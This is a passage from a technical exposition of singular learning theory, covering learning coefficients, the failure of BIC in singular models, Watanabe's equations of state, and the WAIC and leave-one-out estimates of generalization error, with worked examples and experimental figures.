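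Divide the marginal likelihood by the likelihood of the true distribution and ignore the random part of the training error for the moment. What remains is the prior average of exp(−nK(w)). This exponential is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it, so the average is roughly V(1/n). Taking logarithms gives the form that Watanabe proves with the random part included:

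−log Zₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

The second result follows from the first by subtraction. The Bayesian prediction gives the next observation the probability Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, so the expected generalization error is the increase in the penalty from adding one observation. Yamazaki and Watanabe calculate this as λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n. The subtraction is not quite a proof, because a bounded remainder could change a lot from one n to the next. Watanabe avoids this problem by deriving λ/n directly from the limiting posterior.

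For N(w³, 1) with true mean zero, the Bayesian generalization error is thus about 1/(6n), a third of the MLE's 1/(2n). In the product model, the Bayesian error approaches 1/(2n), the same as the MLE's, but slowly because of the log log n term. At ten thousand observations, the error is still only about 0.40/n.

The contrast is larger in the linear network with 50 inputs, one hidden unit and 50 outputs. It has 99 parameters after removing the surplus one, so a regular model of this size would have an error of 49.5/n. At the singular point where the true matrix is zero, the MLE's error is about 95/n, which is half of the gap of 190/n found earlier and roughly twice the regular model's error. The divergence there is comparable to ‖u‖²‖v‖², where u and v are the vectors of incoming and outgoing weights. Each factor has a learning coefficient of 25, so by the product rule the Bayesian error is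 25/n, about half the regular model's error.

None of this yet gives the gap between training and generalization error. The Bayesian training error depends on a second constant, the singular fluctuation.

### Why BIC is wrong

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC; Schwarz, 1978) approximates the log marginal likelihood by the maximized log likelihood minus (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) traces the d/2 to the Gaussian integral in the Laplace approximation, which shrinks like n^(−d/2). Singular models have no such Gaussian integral, and their penalty is λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient.

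Drton and Plummer illustrate the difference with a mixture of two unit-variance normal distributions, which has three parameters. They gave the mixing proportion a uniform prior and each mean a normal prior with standard deviation 4. They simulated 200 data sets at each of several sample sizes from 50 to 100 and estimated each marginal likelihood by averaging over ten million draws from the prior. When the data came from two groups with means −2 and 2, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured relative to the true distribution, had a slope of −2.98 in log n, compared with the −3 expected under BIC. When the data came from a single standard normal distribution, the slope was −1.62, close to the −1.5 that follows from λ = ¾. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives the same λ for this case. At 1,000 observations, penalties of 3/2 log n and ¾ log n give marginal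 likelihoods that differ by a factor of about 180.

In singular problems, BIC loses its justification as an approximation to Bayesian model comparison. But as Drton and Plummer say, it is still known to select the right model in many of these problems as the sample size grows, because many other penalties would do so too.

Replacing d/2 with λ is circular, since λ depends on the true distribution, which the comparison is meant to find. Estimating the true distribution first does not help. In the mixture, λ jumps from ¾ to 3/2 as soon as the two groups differ at all, and an estimated mixture almost always has two different groups. Drton and Plummer's criterion, sBIC, therefore averages the approximations for different possible true distributions, with weights that depend on the data.

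Watanabe's alternative, WBIC, does not require λ. It raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n before forming the posterior, then averages n Lₙ(w) over this posterior, which is much flatter than the ordinary one. The average of nK(w) over the flattened posterior is about λ log n, so WBIC already includes the penalty. Computing it requires sampling from the flattened posterior.

### A factorization with surplus hidden units

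Suppose a linear network with six inputs and six outputs learns a true matrix of rank 3. With H hidden units, the network has 12H parameters, but three hidden units are enough to represent the matrix.

The 6 × 6 matrices of rank 3 form a smooth set of dimension 27, which contributes 27/2 = 13.5 to λ. The rest of λ comes from the product of a 3 × (H − 3) matrix and an (H − 3) × 3 matrix, whose true value is zero. For H = 4, these are a column and a row of three numbers each. The divergence is comparable to the product of their squared lengths, so the product rule gives 3/2 with multiplicity 2, for a total of λ = 15. Larger values of H need the general formula, which Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found in 2005. According to *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), it covers every combination of layer sizes and true rank.

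| Hidden units | Half the parameters | Half the parameters left after removing symmetry | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 2 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 17 | 2 |

The third column corrects for the symmetry of the factorization, which makes H² parameters redundant whatever the true distribution is. With three hidden units, this symmetry accounts for the whole drop from 18 to 13.5, and the model is really a regular one with 27 parameters. With four, λ is 9 below half the parameter count, of which symmetry accounts for 8 and the singularity for 1. With six, symmetry accounts for 18 and the singularity for 1.

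So singularities explain little of the difference between λ and the half-count in this example. For six hidden units, a proper parameter count gives a predicted error of 18/n, and the actual value is 17/n. From eight hidden units on, λ stays at 18, half the number of entries in the matrix. Watanabe used the same factorization to test the theory by sampling.

The singular part matters more when the true matrix is simpler. If that matrix is zero, λ for six hidden units is 13.5, 4.5 below the value after removing symmetry.

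*A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026) makes the same distinction for networks whose activation function is a power of its input. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group. If small steps from every true parameter change the function in d independent directions, then λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the number of directions drops to r at a true parameter where the symmetries still act freely, then λ is at most (d + r)/4, which is less than d/2.

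Some singularities therefore do not affect λ, though they can still affect the error of the MLE. Graziani distinguishes points where separate branches of the set of functions meet from points where the parametrization degenerates. Only the second kind lowers λ. In a simple example of the first kind, the data are two-dimensional and normal with identity covariance, the mean lies on a figure-eight curve, and the true mean is where the curve crosses itself at a right angle. Two parameter values give the true distribution, and the divergence is quadratic near each, so the Bayesian error is 1/(2n), as in a regular model with one parameter. The MLE lies on whichever branch fits the noise better, and its error is about 0.82/n.

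### Dependence on the truth and the prior

With a smooth prior that is positive everywhere, λ is at most d/2, and how far below depends on the true distribution. The tanh unit a·tanh(bx) has two parameters, and its λ is 1 if the true function is 2·tanh(x) and ½ if the true function is zero. The model N(w³, 1) has one parameter, and its λ is ½ for any nonzero true mean.

All smooth positive priors give the same λ, because multiplying the density by a bounded positive function changes V(ε) only by a bounded factor. A prior that is zero or infinite at some true parameters can change λ. For example, under the mixture prior proportional to (a(1 − a))^(η−1), the posterior concentrates on different lines of true parameters for small and large η. When the model has two normal groups and the truth has only one, the empty-group lines have learning coefficient (1 + η)/2 and the line of identical groups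 has ¾. λ is the smaller of the two, which is (1 + η)/2 for η below ½ and ¾ for η above it.

Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. It spreads its mass over distributions according to how well data can distinguish them, and it is zero at singular points. Watanabe's review states that λ is then at least d/2 in a singular model. In N(w³, 1) the Jeffreys density is proportional to w², which changes V(ε) from (2ε)^(1/6) to (2ε)^(1/2) and λ from 1/6 to ½. For the tanh unit with true function zero, λ rises from ½ to 1. The Bayesian error is then 1/n, which is worse than the MLE's 0.7/n. (The product model has no Jeffreys prior, since the determinant is zero everywhere.)

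The small values of λ therefore come from the prior as much as from the model. Amari and colleagues warn that a prior that looks neutral over the parameters is far from neutral over the distributions. A singular distribution corresponds to infinitely many parameters, so a smooth prior gives it infinitely more weight than a regular one. They think this is why Bayesian methods avoid overfitting in large networks, but add that no theory explains how to choose the prior.

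A smooth prior implicitly favors small models. If the truth is a small model, the generalization error is λ/n to leading order, with a small λ. If the truth is a fixed regular point, the error is d/(2n) to the same order for any smooth positive prior, so favoring small models does not increase the error at that order.

### Which values are known

Resolving singularities by hand is hard, and for a long time researchers derived λ one model at a time. Exact values are known for some mixtures and Bayesian networks and for restricted Boltzmann machines. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) added exact values for factor analysis, which explains correlations among observed variables by a few hidden ones.

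An upper bound is easier to obtain than an exact value because it only requires finding one region with enough prior mass. Yamazaki and Watanabe derived such a bound for Bayesian networks with any number of independent hidden nodes. If a single hidden node has more states than the true distribution requires, each surplus state adds at most 1 to their bound, however many parameters describe it. For example, with three states instead of two and ten parameters per state, the bound is 11.5, while half the parameter count is 16. The bound is loose, because when the surplus state is nearly empty, the divergence typically rises as the square of that state's probability, which would add only ½.

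**Deep linear networks.** In 2024, Aoyagi derived the learning coefficient λ of these networks for any number of layers. The result assumes that the true function is linear and that its rank is no larger than the width of the narrowest layer, as *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) explains. With layers of width six and a true matrix of rank 3, as before, two layers of weights have 72 parameters and λ = 17. Three layers have 108 parameters and λ = 16.5. Each further layer adds 36 parameters and leaves λ unchanged. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, adds bias terms, which raise λ by half the number of outputs. The same paper treats ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the inputs into regions where the same units are active, since the network is linear in each region.

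*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first algorithm that always finds the exact value of λ for two-parameter models whose divergence behaves like a polynomial. The algorithm starts from an older geometric method, which plots each term aⁱbʲ of the divergence at the point (i, j) and takes the smallest convex region containing these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the method gives λ = 1/δ. For a² + b⁴, the diagonal enters through the line from (2, 0) to (0, 4), so δ = 4/3 and λ = ¾.

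The method gives the wrong λ when the coordinates are badly chosen. For (a − b)² it gives 1, but the correct value is ½ because the divergence depends only on a − b. One has to change coordinates first, and earlier versions of the method could go on changing them forever. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that finitely many changes are enough. They also find polynomial networks with repeated weights in which λ falls as layers are added. The simplest such model is N(w^L, 1), which applies the same weight L times and has λ = 1/(2L) when the true mean is zero.

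**One hidden layer.** For tanh networks with one input, one output, no biases and true function zero, the exact value for H hidden units is

λ = (H + k² + k)/(4k + 2), where k is √H rounded down

For a tanh network with 100 hidden units and 200 parameters, the learning coefficient λ is 5, while half the parameter count is 100. Symmetry explains none of this difference, because the network has only finitely many symmetries.

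*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a way to see where such a small number comes from. When the incoming weights are small, each tanh unit is a sum of x, x³, x⁵ and so on, with rapidly shrinking coefficients. 2λ is the number of these powers whose exponents, added from the smallest up, total H, the number of incoming weights of the surplus units. For H = 100, 2λ is ten, because 1 + 3 + … + 19 = 100, so the network behaves as if it had ten parameters.

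Kurumadani's rule covers any number of inputs and outputs and general analytic activation functions, with some restrictions for polynomial ones. It gives an upper bound on λ that matches the known values when there is one input but can be too high when there are more. In the 6 × 6 factorization, the bound is 15, 16.5 and 18 for four, five and six hidden units, while the exact values are 15, 16 and 17.

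Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, compares two ways of training wide networks of this kind. One trains all the weights, and the other fixes the incoming weights at random and trains only the outgoing ones. With the incoming weights fixed, the model is regular, so its error with H hidden units and N outputs is HN/(2n). When all the weights are trained, Watanabe proves an upper bound on the error that grows more slowly than H. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, this bound is about 13,737/n, compared with an error of 500,000/n when the incoming weights are fixed. Training all the weights therefore doubles the number of trained parameters but reduces the error by a factor of at least 36.

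The proof considers only parameters whose incoming weights are all small. This region has less prior mass, which raises the bound, but within it every hidden unit is nearly a linear function of the inputs. With 100 inputs, at most 100 of these linear functions are independent, even though there are 10,000 hidden units, so the data need to determine far fewer combinations of the outgoing weights. Amari and colleagues describe the same preference for singular points. The true function here is zero, the simplest possible. With a single output and many inputs, the bound is no better than the error with fixed weights. The result also requires n to be much larger than H, and an error of 13,737/n is small only when there are far more than 13,737 observations.

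## Four errors and the equations that connect them

The learning coefficient λ determines the Bayesian generalization error, λ/n, but not the training error, so it does not determine the gap between them. Watanabe found how the two errors are related by comparing two ways of making predictions from the same posterior.

### Bayes and Gibbs errors

Raise the likelihood to a power β before forming the posterior, so that the posterior density is proportional to

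φ(w) [p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w)]^β

β is the inverse temperature, a term from statistical physics. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. As β grows, the posterior concentrates on the parameters that fit the data best, so a very large β approximates maximum likelihood. Angle brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote an average over this posterior.

Bayes prediction averages the distributions of all parameters and uses ⟨p(x|w)⟩. Gibbs prediction draws a single parameter w from the posterior and uses p(x|w). Each method has a generalization error and a training error:

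- Bayes generalization error: B_g = ∫ q(x) log [ q(x) / ⟨p(x|w)⟩ ] dx
- Bayes training error: B_t = (1/n) Σ log [ q(xᵢ) / ⟨p(xᵢ|w)⟩ ]
- Gibbs generalization error: G_g = ⟨K(w)⟩
- Gibbs training error: G_t = ⟨Kₙ(w)⟩

K(w) and Kₙ(w) are the generalization and training errors of a single parameter w. The Gibbs errors are the averages of these over the random draw of w. Because −log is a convex function, averaging the distributions before taking the logarithm never increases the error, so B_g ≤ G_g and B_t ≤ G_t for every data set.

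In the normal model with ten unknown means, 1,000 observations, a flat prior and β = 1, the expected Bayes errors are 0.005 on new data and −0.005 on the training data, the same as for the MLE. The expected Gibbs errors are 0.010 on new data and 0 on the training data, so a parameter drawn from the posterior fits the training data about as well as the true parameter does.

### The equations of state

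Watanabe's main theorem expresses both gaps in terms of the two training errors:

E[B_g] − E[B_t] = 2β (E[G_t] − E[B_t]) + o(1/n)

E[G_g] − E[G_t] = 2β (E[G_t] − E[B_t]) + o(1/n)

where E is the average over data sets and o(1/n) stands for terms that are negligible compared with 1/n. In the normal example, the right-hand side is 2 × (0 + 0.005) = 0.01, which is the classical d/n. The unknown log q(xᵢ) appears in both training errors and cancels from their difference, so one can compute that difference from the data and the posterior. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is based on this fact.

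Watanabe calls these formulas equations of state because, under the theory's technical conditions, they hold for any true distribution, model, prior and singularity.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a conservation law:

G_g − B_g = G_t − B_t

The advantage of Bayes prediction over Gibbs prediction is therefore the same on new data as on training data, both on average and, to leading order, in each large data set. Watanabe also shows that no other linear combination of the Bayes and Gibbs errors has this property in general.

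### Why a variance determines the gap

*Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory* (Watanabe, 2010) gives a shorter derivation, which changes the weight of one observation at a time. Suppose one observation x has weight α in the posterior and all the others have weight β. Increasing α moves the posterior toward parameters that give x a higher probability, and the average log loss on x falls at a rate equal to the posterior variance of log p(x|w).

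A new observation has α = 0, because it played no part in forming the posterior, and a training observation has α = β. If the variance hardly changes between these two weights, the average loss on a training observation is lower by β times the variance. Hence

E[G_g] − E[G_t] ≈ β E[V]/n

where V is the functional variance, the posterior variance of log p(xᵢ|w) summed over the training points.

The same variance separates Bayes prediction from Gibbs prediction. If a quantity f varies little under the posterior, then

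−log⟨exp(−f)⟩ ≈ ⟨f⟩ − ½ Var(f)

With f = log q(x) − log p(x|w), averaging over the training points gives B_t ≈ G_t − V/(2n). By the law of large numbers, averaging over new data gives the same difference between B_g and G_g, so G_g − B_g ≈ G_t − B_t, which is the conservation law. Substituting 2(G_t − B_t) for V/n in the formula for the gap then gives the equations of state.

This argument does not depend on the shape of the set of true parameters. In a singular model, however, one has to prove that the variance is small and stable enough for the approximations to hold.

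### The proof from the standard form

Watanabe's original proof starts from the standard form of the training error and the limiting posterior described earlier. Only parameters close to the true ones affect the errors at order 1/n. With t = nK(w), the limiting density at inverse temperature β is proportional to

t^(λ−1) exp(−βt + β√t ξ(u))

where the Gaussian process ξ represents the noise. The training error of a single parameter, multiplied by n, is t − √t ξ in this limit. The Gibbs errors are therefore

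n G_g = ⟨t⟩ and n G_t = ⟨t⟩ − ⟨√t ξ⟩

so the Gibbs gap is ⟨√t ξ⟩/n. It measures how far the posterior has followed the noise in the sample.

The rest of the proof consists of two integrations by parts. The first is over t, with the data held fixed:

⟨t⟩ = λ/β + ½⟨√t ξ⟩

Adding the two Gibbs errors now cancels the noise term and leaves

G_g + G_t ≈ 2λ/(βn)

Each of the two errors varies from sample to sample, but in the limit their sum does not.

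The second integration is over the noise. For a standard normal variable z and a smooth function F that does not grow too fast, E[z F(z)] = E[F′(z)]. The noise affects the posterior only through the factor exp(β√t ξ), so differentiating a posterior average with respect to the noise gives β times a posterior covariance. Applied to the whole Gaussian process, the formula becomes

E⟨√t ξ⟩ = β E[V]

The Gibbs gap is therefore β E[V]/n on average, in agreement with the argument from weights.

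The second step is simplest in a regular model with one parameter, such as N(w, 1) with true mean zero. Let z = √n x̄. With a flat prior, the posterior of √n w is normal with mean z and variance 1/β. The term ⟨√t ξ⟩ equals z², which is 1 on average. The functional variance is close to 1/β, so β E[V] is also close to 1.

Watanabe also proves that rare, very bad samples do not dominate the averages, by bounding the moments of the noise's largest value over the parameter set.

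### The singular fluctuation

The equations still contain an unknown quantity, the average functional variance. Watanabe defines the singular fluctuation as

ν = (β/2) lim E[V]

as n grows. Together, λ and ν determine all four errors. The limits, multiplied by n, are as follows.

| | Generalization error × n | Training error × n | Gap × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | (λ − ν)/β + ν | (λ − ν)/β − ν | 2ν |
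| Gibbs | λ/β + ν | λ/β − ν | 2ν |

At β = 1, ν cancels from the Bayes generalization error, leaving λ/n. The Bayes training error is (λ − 2ν)/n, so the gap is 2ν/n. Watanabe checked the λ/n prediction with the 6 × 6 matrix factorization whose true rank is 3, using 500 observations and 25 data sets for each model size. For three to six hidden units, the theoretical errors are 0.027, 0.030, 0.032 and 0.034. The measured averages were 0.0284, 0.0308, 0.0330 and 0.0350, which are 3 to 5 percent higher.

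In a regular model that contains the truth, λ = ν = d/2 for every β. The Bayes generalization error is then d/(2n), the Bayes training error is −d/(2n), and the gap between them is d/n. The classical relation combines three claims, which can fail separately in a singular model. The generalization error at β = 1 is d/(2n) only if λ = d/2, and the gap is d/n only if ν = d/2. The training error is the negative of the generalization error only if λ = ν, because the two errors sum to 2(λ − ν)/(βn).

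The table below gives the Bayesian errors at β = 1 and the maximum likelihood gap for models from earlier sections, each with the truth at its singular point. It also includes the regular model N(w, 1) for comparison. The priors are uniform, and all errors are multiplied by n.

| Model | Parameters | Generalization error (λ) | Training error (λ − 2ν) | Gap (2ν) | MLE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
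| N(w, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| N(ab, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| N(w³, 1) | 1 | 0.17 | −0.39 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Mean on a figure eight | 1 | 0.5 | −0.85 | 1.35 | 1.64 |
| Cone of width c = 1 | 10 | 0.5 | −1.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 |

Among the four singular models, the parameter count overestimates the gap for N(ab, 1), N(w³, 1) and the cone, and underestimates it for the figure eight. In N(w³, 1), the uniform prior on w puts much of its mass on means near zero. This narrows the posterior of the mean and so reduces the functional variance.

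The product model behaves like a regular model with one parameter because it is quasi-regular. In *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, Yamada and Watanabe (2011) call a case quasi-regular if the divergence is comparable to u₁² + … + u_g², where each u is a product of parameters and no parameter appears in more than one product. They prove that λ = ν = g/2 if the prior is positive everywhere. The posterior of the products is then approximately normal, as it was for ab.

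One of their examples is a regression with output ax² + b·tanh(cx) plus noise, where the true function is zero. Its products are a and bc, so the three parameters produce a gap of 2/n and the two errors still mirror each other. If ax² is replaced with ax, the case is no longer quasi-regular, because b·tanh(cx) is close to bcx when c is small and nearly duplicates the first term. The divergence then behaves like (a + bc)² + b²c⁶, which gives λ = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. The theorem also applies only to Bayesian errors. Yamada and Watanabe note that the maximum likelihood errors in a quasi-regular case generally differ from those of a regular model.

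The two constants can also differ in a regular model that does not contain the true distribution. Watanabe (2009) proves in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* that λ is then d/2 and ν is half of Takeuchi's trace tr(IJ⁻¹). In the earlier example of ten normal means, suppose the true variance is 2 but the model assumes 1. Measured from the best parameter in the model, the Bayes errors are 0.005 on new data and −0.015 on the training data. The MLE's errors are 0.010 and −0.010, so the gap between new and training data is 0.020 for both methods.

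### The cone with a uniform prior

Amari and colleagues calculated the Bayesian errors of the cone model, with the truth at its tip and uniform priors over the direction ω and the distance from the tip. Let s be √n times that distance, negative on the opposite half of the cone. The log likelihood, relative to the tip, is again s Y(ω) − ½ s², where Y(ω) is the component of the scaled sample mean along direction ω. For a fixed direction, the posterior of s is therefore normal with mean Y(ω) and variance 1. Integrating over s gives each direction a posterior weight proportional to exp(½Y(ω)²).

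The marginal likelihood relative to the tip is thus proportional to n^(−1/2) times the average of exp(½Y²) over all directions. The scaled sample mean has the same distribution for every n, so the expected logarithm of that average does not depend on n. Adding one observation therefore changes the expected log marginal likelihood only through the factor n^(−1/2). The expected Bayes generalization error is the size of this change, which is exactly ½ log((n + 1)/n), or about 1/(2n), for any number of parameters.

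The training error does depend on the number of parameters. The Gibbs errors at β = 1 are

n G_g = ½⟨s²⟩ = ½ + ½⟨Y²⟩

n G_t = ½⟨s²⟩ − ⟨sY⟩ = ½ − ½⟨Y²⟩

Their sum is 1, which is 2λ, and the gap is ⟨Y²⟩/n. By the conservation law, the Bayes gap is the same to leading order. Y² has mean 1 for any fixed direction, but the posterior gives more weight to directions with a large Y², so E⟨Y²⟩ is greater than 1. Therefore ν is greater than λ = ½, and the Bayes training error is further below zero than the Bayes generalization error is above it.

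For maximum likelihood, the corresponding gap is E[max Y²]/n, because the MLE uses only the best direction. At inverse temperature β, the weights are exp(½βY²), so the Bayes gap rises from about 1/n for very small β to the MLE's E[max Y²]/n for very large β. As β grows, the sum of the Bayes errors, 2(λ − ν)/(βn), tends to zero because ν stays bounded. This is why the MLE's errors are equal and opposite at the tip of the cone, although the Bayes errors at β = 1 are not.

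Averaging over directions matters most in large models. As the number of parameters grows with c fixed, E⟨Y²⟩ approaches 1 + 2c² (3 for c = 1), while the MLE's value grows without limit. In high dimensions, almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given noise vector. The few that fit the noise well have too little prior mass to dominate the posterior unless the temperature is low.

Amari and colleagues attribute the constant generalization error to the uniform prior. Under Jeffreys' prior, the generalization error is d/(2n), as in a regular model with d parameters. For ten parameters and c = 1, this is 5/n, worse than the MLE's 4/n. The training error does not mirror the generalization error under this prior either.

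### A small neural network

*Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) measures the errors of a tanh network with three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs. The network has 18 parameters, but the true function needs only one hidden unit. Watanabe generated 100 data sets of 200 observations each and approximated each posterior with 2,000 sampled parameter vectors.

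The average Bayes errors were 0.0264 on new data and −0.0511 on the training data. Classical theory, which counts parameters, predicts 0.045 and −0.045. The network generalized better than a regular model of its size and fitted the training data more closely. These two deviations partly cancel in the gap between the errors, which was 0.0775, not far below the classical 0.09. Comparing only the gaps would make the classical theory look more accurate than it was.

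Watanabe estimated λ at 5.6 and ν at 7.9, while both would be 9 in a regular model. The estimate of ν implies a gap of 0.079, close to the measured value. ν also varied with the temperature. Its estimated derivative with respect to β was 3.6 at β = 1, whereas in a regular model it is zero.

### What the equations leave open

The equations of state equate averages over data sets, and the two sides can differ for any single data set. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, write each error as a constant plus random terms. In their expansion, one random variable determines the actual gap and another determines the functional variance, and only their means are related. In the ten-dimensional normal example, the estimate from the functional variance is almost exactly 0.01 in every sample, although the actual gap varies considerably.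 For the tanh network, the reported variances and correlation imply that the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.027 around its average of 0.0775.

The equations also require a posterior. If one fits a single parameter value, Bayes and Gibbs prediction are identical and the difference between their training errors is zero. Maximum likelihood corresponds to β = ∞, so the right-hand side becomes infinity times zero. This product can have a finite limit, as it does for the cone, but finding it requires the posterior at large finite β, which the training error of one fitted network does not provide.

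Watanabe points out that the equations of state give no information about the singularity. They hold universally because they do not contain λ or ν. The two equations give two relations between the averages of the four unknown errors. The sum of the Gibbs errors gives a third, which requires λ. A fourth would determine all four averages, but Watanabe saw no sign of one and conjectured that the missing value depends on the covariance of the noise process on the true set.

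Researchers know much less about ν than about λ. *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009) describes the relation between ν and singularity theory as unknown. Two years later, Yamada and Watanabe gave exact values of ν for quasi-regular cases, which they described as the first for any singular case. Outside those cases, one usually has to estimate ν from the functional variance, even in models where λ is known exactly, such as matrix factorization.

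## Estimating generalization from training data with WAIC and cross-validation

The equations of state relate errors, and nobody can compute an error without knowing the true distribution q(x). The losses that a statistician works with differ from the errors only by the average of −log q(x). Adding this average to both sides of the first equation gives

E[Bayes generalization loss] ≈ E[Bayes training loss + 2β (Gibbs training loss − Bayes training loss)]

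Everything inside the brackets on the right comes from the training data and the posterior. In 2007 Watanabe proposed the bracketed expression as an estimate of the generalization loss and named it the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). Averaged over data sets, WAIC differs from the Bayes generalization loss by an amount negligible compared with 1/n.

The later and more common form uses the functional variance V. Since the Gibbs training loss exceeds the Bayes training loss by about V/(2n), the same estimate is, to leading order,

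WAIC = Bayes training loss + βV/n

With the ordinary posterior, β = 1 and the correction is V/n. In the normal model with ten unknown means and 1,000 observations, V is close to 10, so WAIC adds about 0.01 to the training loss, as AIC does. If a regular model does not contain the truth, V tends to Takeuchi's trace tr(IJ⁻¹). For large n, WAIC's correction is then the same as TIC's, but computing V does not require inverting a matrix, the step that fails in singular models. The two criteria still estimate different losses, because WAIC adds the correction to the training loss of Bayes prediction and TIC adds it to that of the MLE.

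### Computing WAIC from posterior draws

Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, describe the computation that most statisticians now use.

1. Draw S parameters from the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their examples use 4,000 draws.
2. Compute log p(xᵢ|w) for every observation and every draw, which gives a table with n columns and S rows.
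3. For each observation, average the probabilities p(xᵢ|w) over the draws and take minus the logarithm. The mean of these n numbers is the Bayes training loss.
4. For each observation, compute the variance of log p(xᵢ|w) over the draws. The sum of these n variances is V.
5. Add V/n to the Bayes training loss.

Step 3 averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because averaging the logarithms would give the Gibbs training loss instead. Vehtari and colleagues report −n times WAIC and call V the effective number of parameters. They also use the contributions of single observations to compute approximate standard errors for one model and for the difference between two.

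### The matrix factorization experiment

Watanabe tested WAIC in the same 6 × 6 factorization experiment used to check the λ/n prediction, with a true matrix of rank 3 and 25 data sets of 500 observations. For each model size, a Metropolis sampler discarded its first 5,000 steps and then kept one parameter every 200 steps until it had 2,000 parameters. The table compares averages over the data sets, with standard deviations in brackets. The WAIC values are relative to the training loss of the true distribution, so they estimate the generalization error.

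| Hidden units | Half the parameters / n | λ/n | Measured error | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0284 (0.0074) | 0.0251 (0.0069) |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.0308 (0.0077) | 0.0272 (0.0082) |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.0330 (0.0084) | 0.0302 (0.0087) |
| 6 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.0350 (0.0088) | 0.0314 (0.0098) |

With six hidden units, the estimate from the raw parameter count is about twice the measured error, while WAIC is 10 percent too low. WAIC is too low for all four sizes, but 25 data sets are too few to show that it is biased. Each average has a standard error of nearly 0.002, and the difference between the two averages is even more uncertain.

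The comparison with 0.072 somewhat overstates WAIC's advantage. The earlier analysis of this model showed that most of the excess in the parameter count comes from the symmetry of the factorization, and removing it gives 0.036. A statistician who knew about the symmetry could therefore have predicted the error about as well as WAIC, which did not require that knowledge.

The model cannot represent the true matrix with one or two hidden units. The measured errors were 6.22 with one unit and 3.01 with two, and the WAIC values were 6.21 and 2.99. On average, WAIC was lowest at three hidden units, the true rank.

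### Leave-one-out cross-validation

Cross-validation also estimates the generalization loss, and it requires no theory of singularities. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes each observation in turn, computes the posterior from the other n − 1, and records the log loss of the Bayes prediction on the removed observation. The leave-one-out loss is the average of these n losses. For independent data, its expected value is exactly the expected generalization loss of a model trained on n − 1 observations, whether or not the model is singular.

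Done directly, this takes n posteriors, but the full posterior is enough in principle. Removing xᵢ from the data divides the posterior density by p(xᵢ|w), and it follows that

p(xᵢ | the other observations) = 1 / ⟨1/p(xᵢ|w)⟩

This is the harmonic mean of the probabilities that the posterior draws give to xᵢ, so the table from step 2 is sufficient.

Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely parameters that give an observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The Bayes prediction is 0.45, with a log loss of 0.7985. Adding the variance of the two log probabilities, 0.0125, gives the observation's contribution to WAIC, 0.8110. The harmonic mean of the two probabilities is 0.4444, with a log loss of 0.8109.

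In 2010 Watanabe proved that this agreement is general. Expand both criteria in the cumulants of log p(xᵢ|w) under the posterior, which are its mean, its variance and then measures of skewness and of the weight of the tails. The first three terms are identical, and the fourth differs by an amount of order 1/n². The two criteria therefore agree on each large data set and not only on average. (At other temperatures the third terms differ too, and the difference is of order n^(−3/2).)

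In the experiment with the 18-parameter tanh network and 200 observations, the average generalization error was 0.0264. Cross-validation gave 0.0298 and WAIC gave 0.0278, again relative to the true distribution. Across the 100 data sets, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.996.

### Why the estimate is low when the error is high

The correlation of either estimate with the actual generalization error was strongly negative, −0.854 for cross-validation and −0.873 for WAIC. This follows from the equations for the four errors. The two Gibbs errors add up to about 2λ/n in every large data set. Each Bayes error is lower than the corresponding Gibbs error by about V/(2n), so the two Bayes errors add up to 2λ/n − V/n. Moving V/n to the other side gives

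Bayes generalization error + (WAIC − training loss of the true distribution) ≈ 2λ/n

The same holds if the leave-one-out loss replaces WAIC. Since the right-hand side is constant, the estimated error must be low whenever the actual error is high. In the tanh experiment, the sum for cross-validation averaged 0.0562 with a standard deviation of 0.0071, while the generalization error alone had a standard deviation of 0.0120.

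Regular models have the same property. In the earlier example of 100 flips of a fair coin, 60 heads gave a training error of −0.0201 and a generalization error of 0.0204. AIC adds 0.01 to the training error, which gives an estimated generalization error of −0.0101. Had the coin come up heads exactly 50 times, the generalization error would have been 0 and the AIC estimate 0.01. In both cases, the generalization error and its AIC estimate add up to about 1/n.

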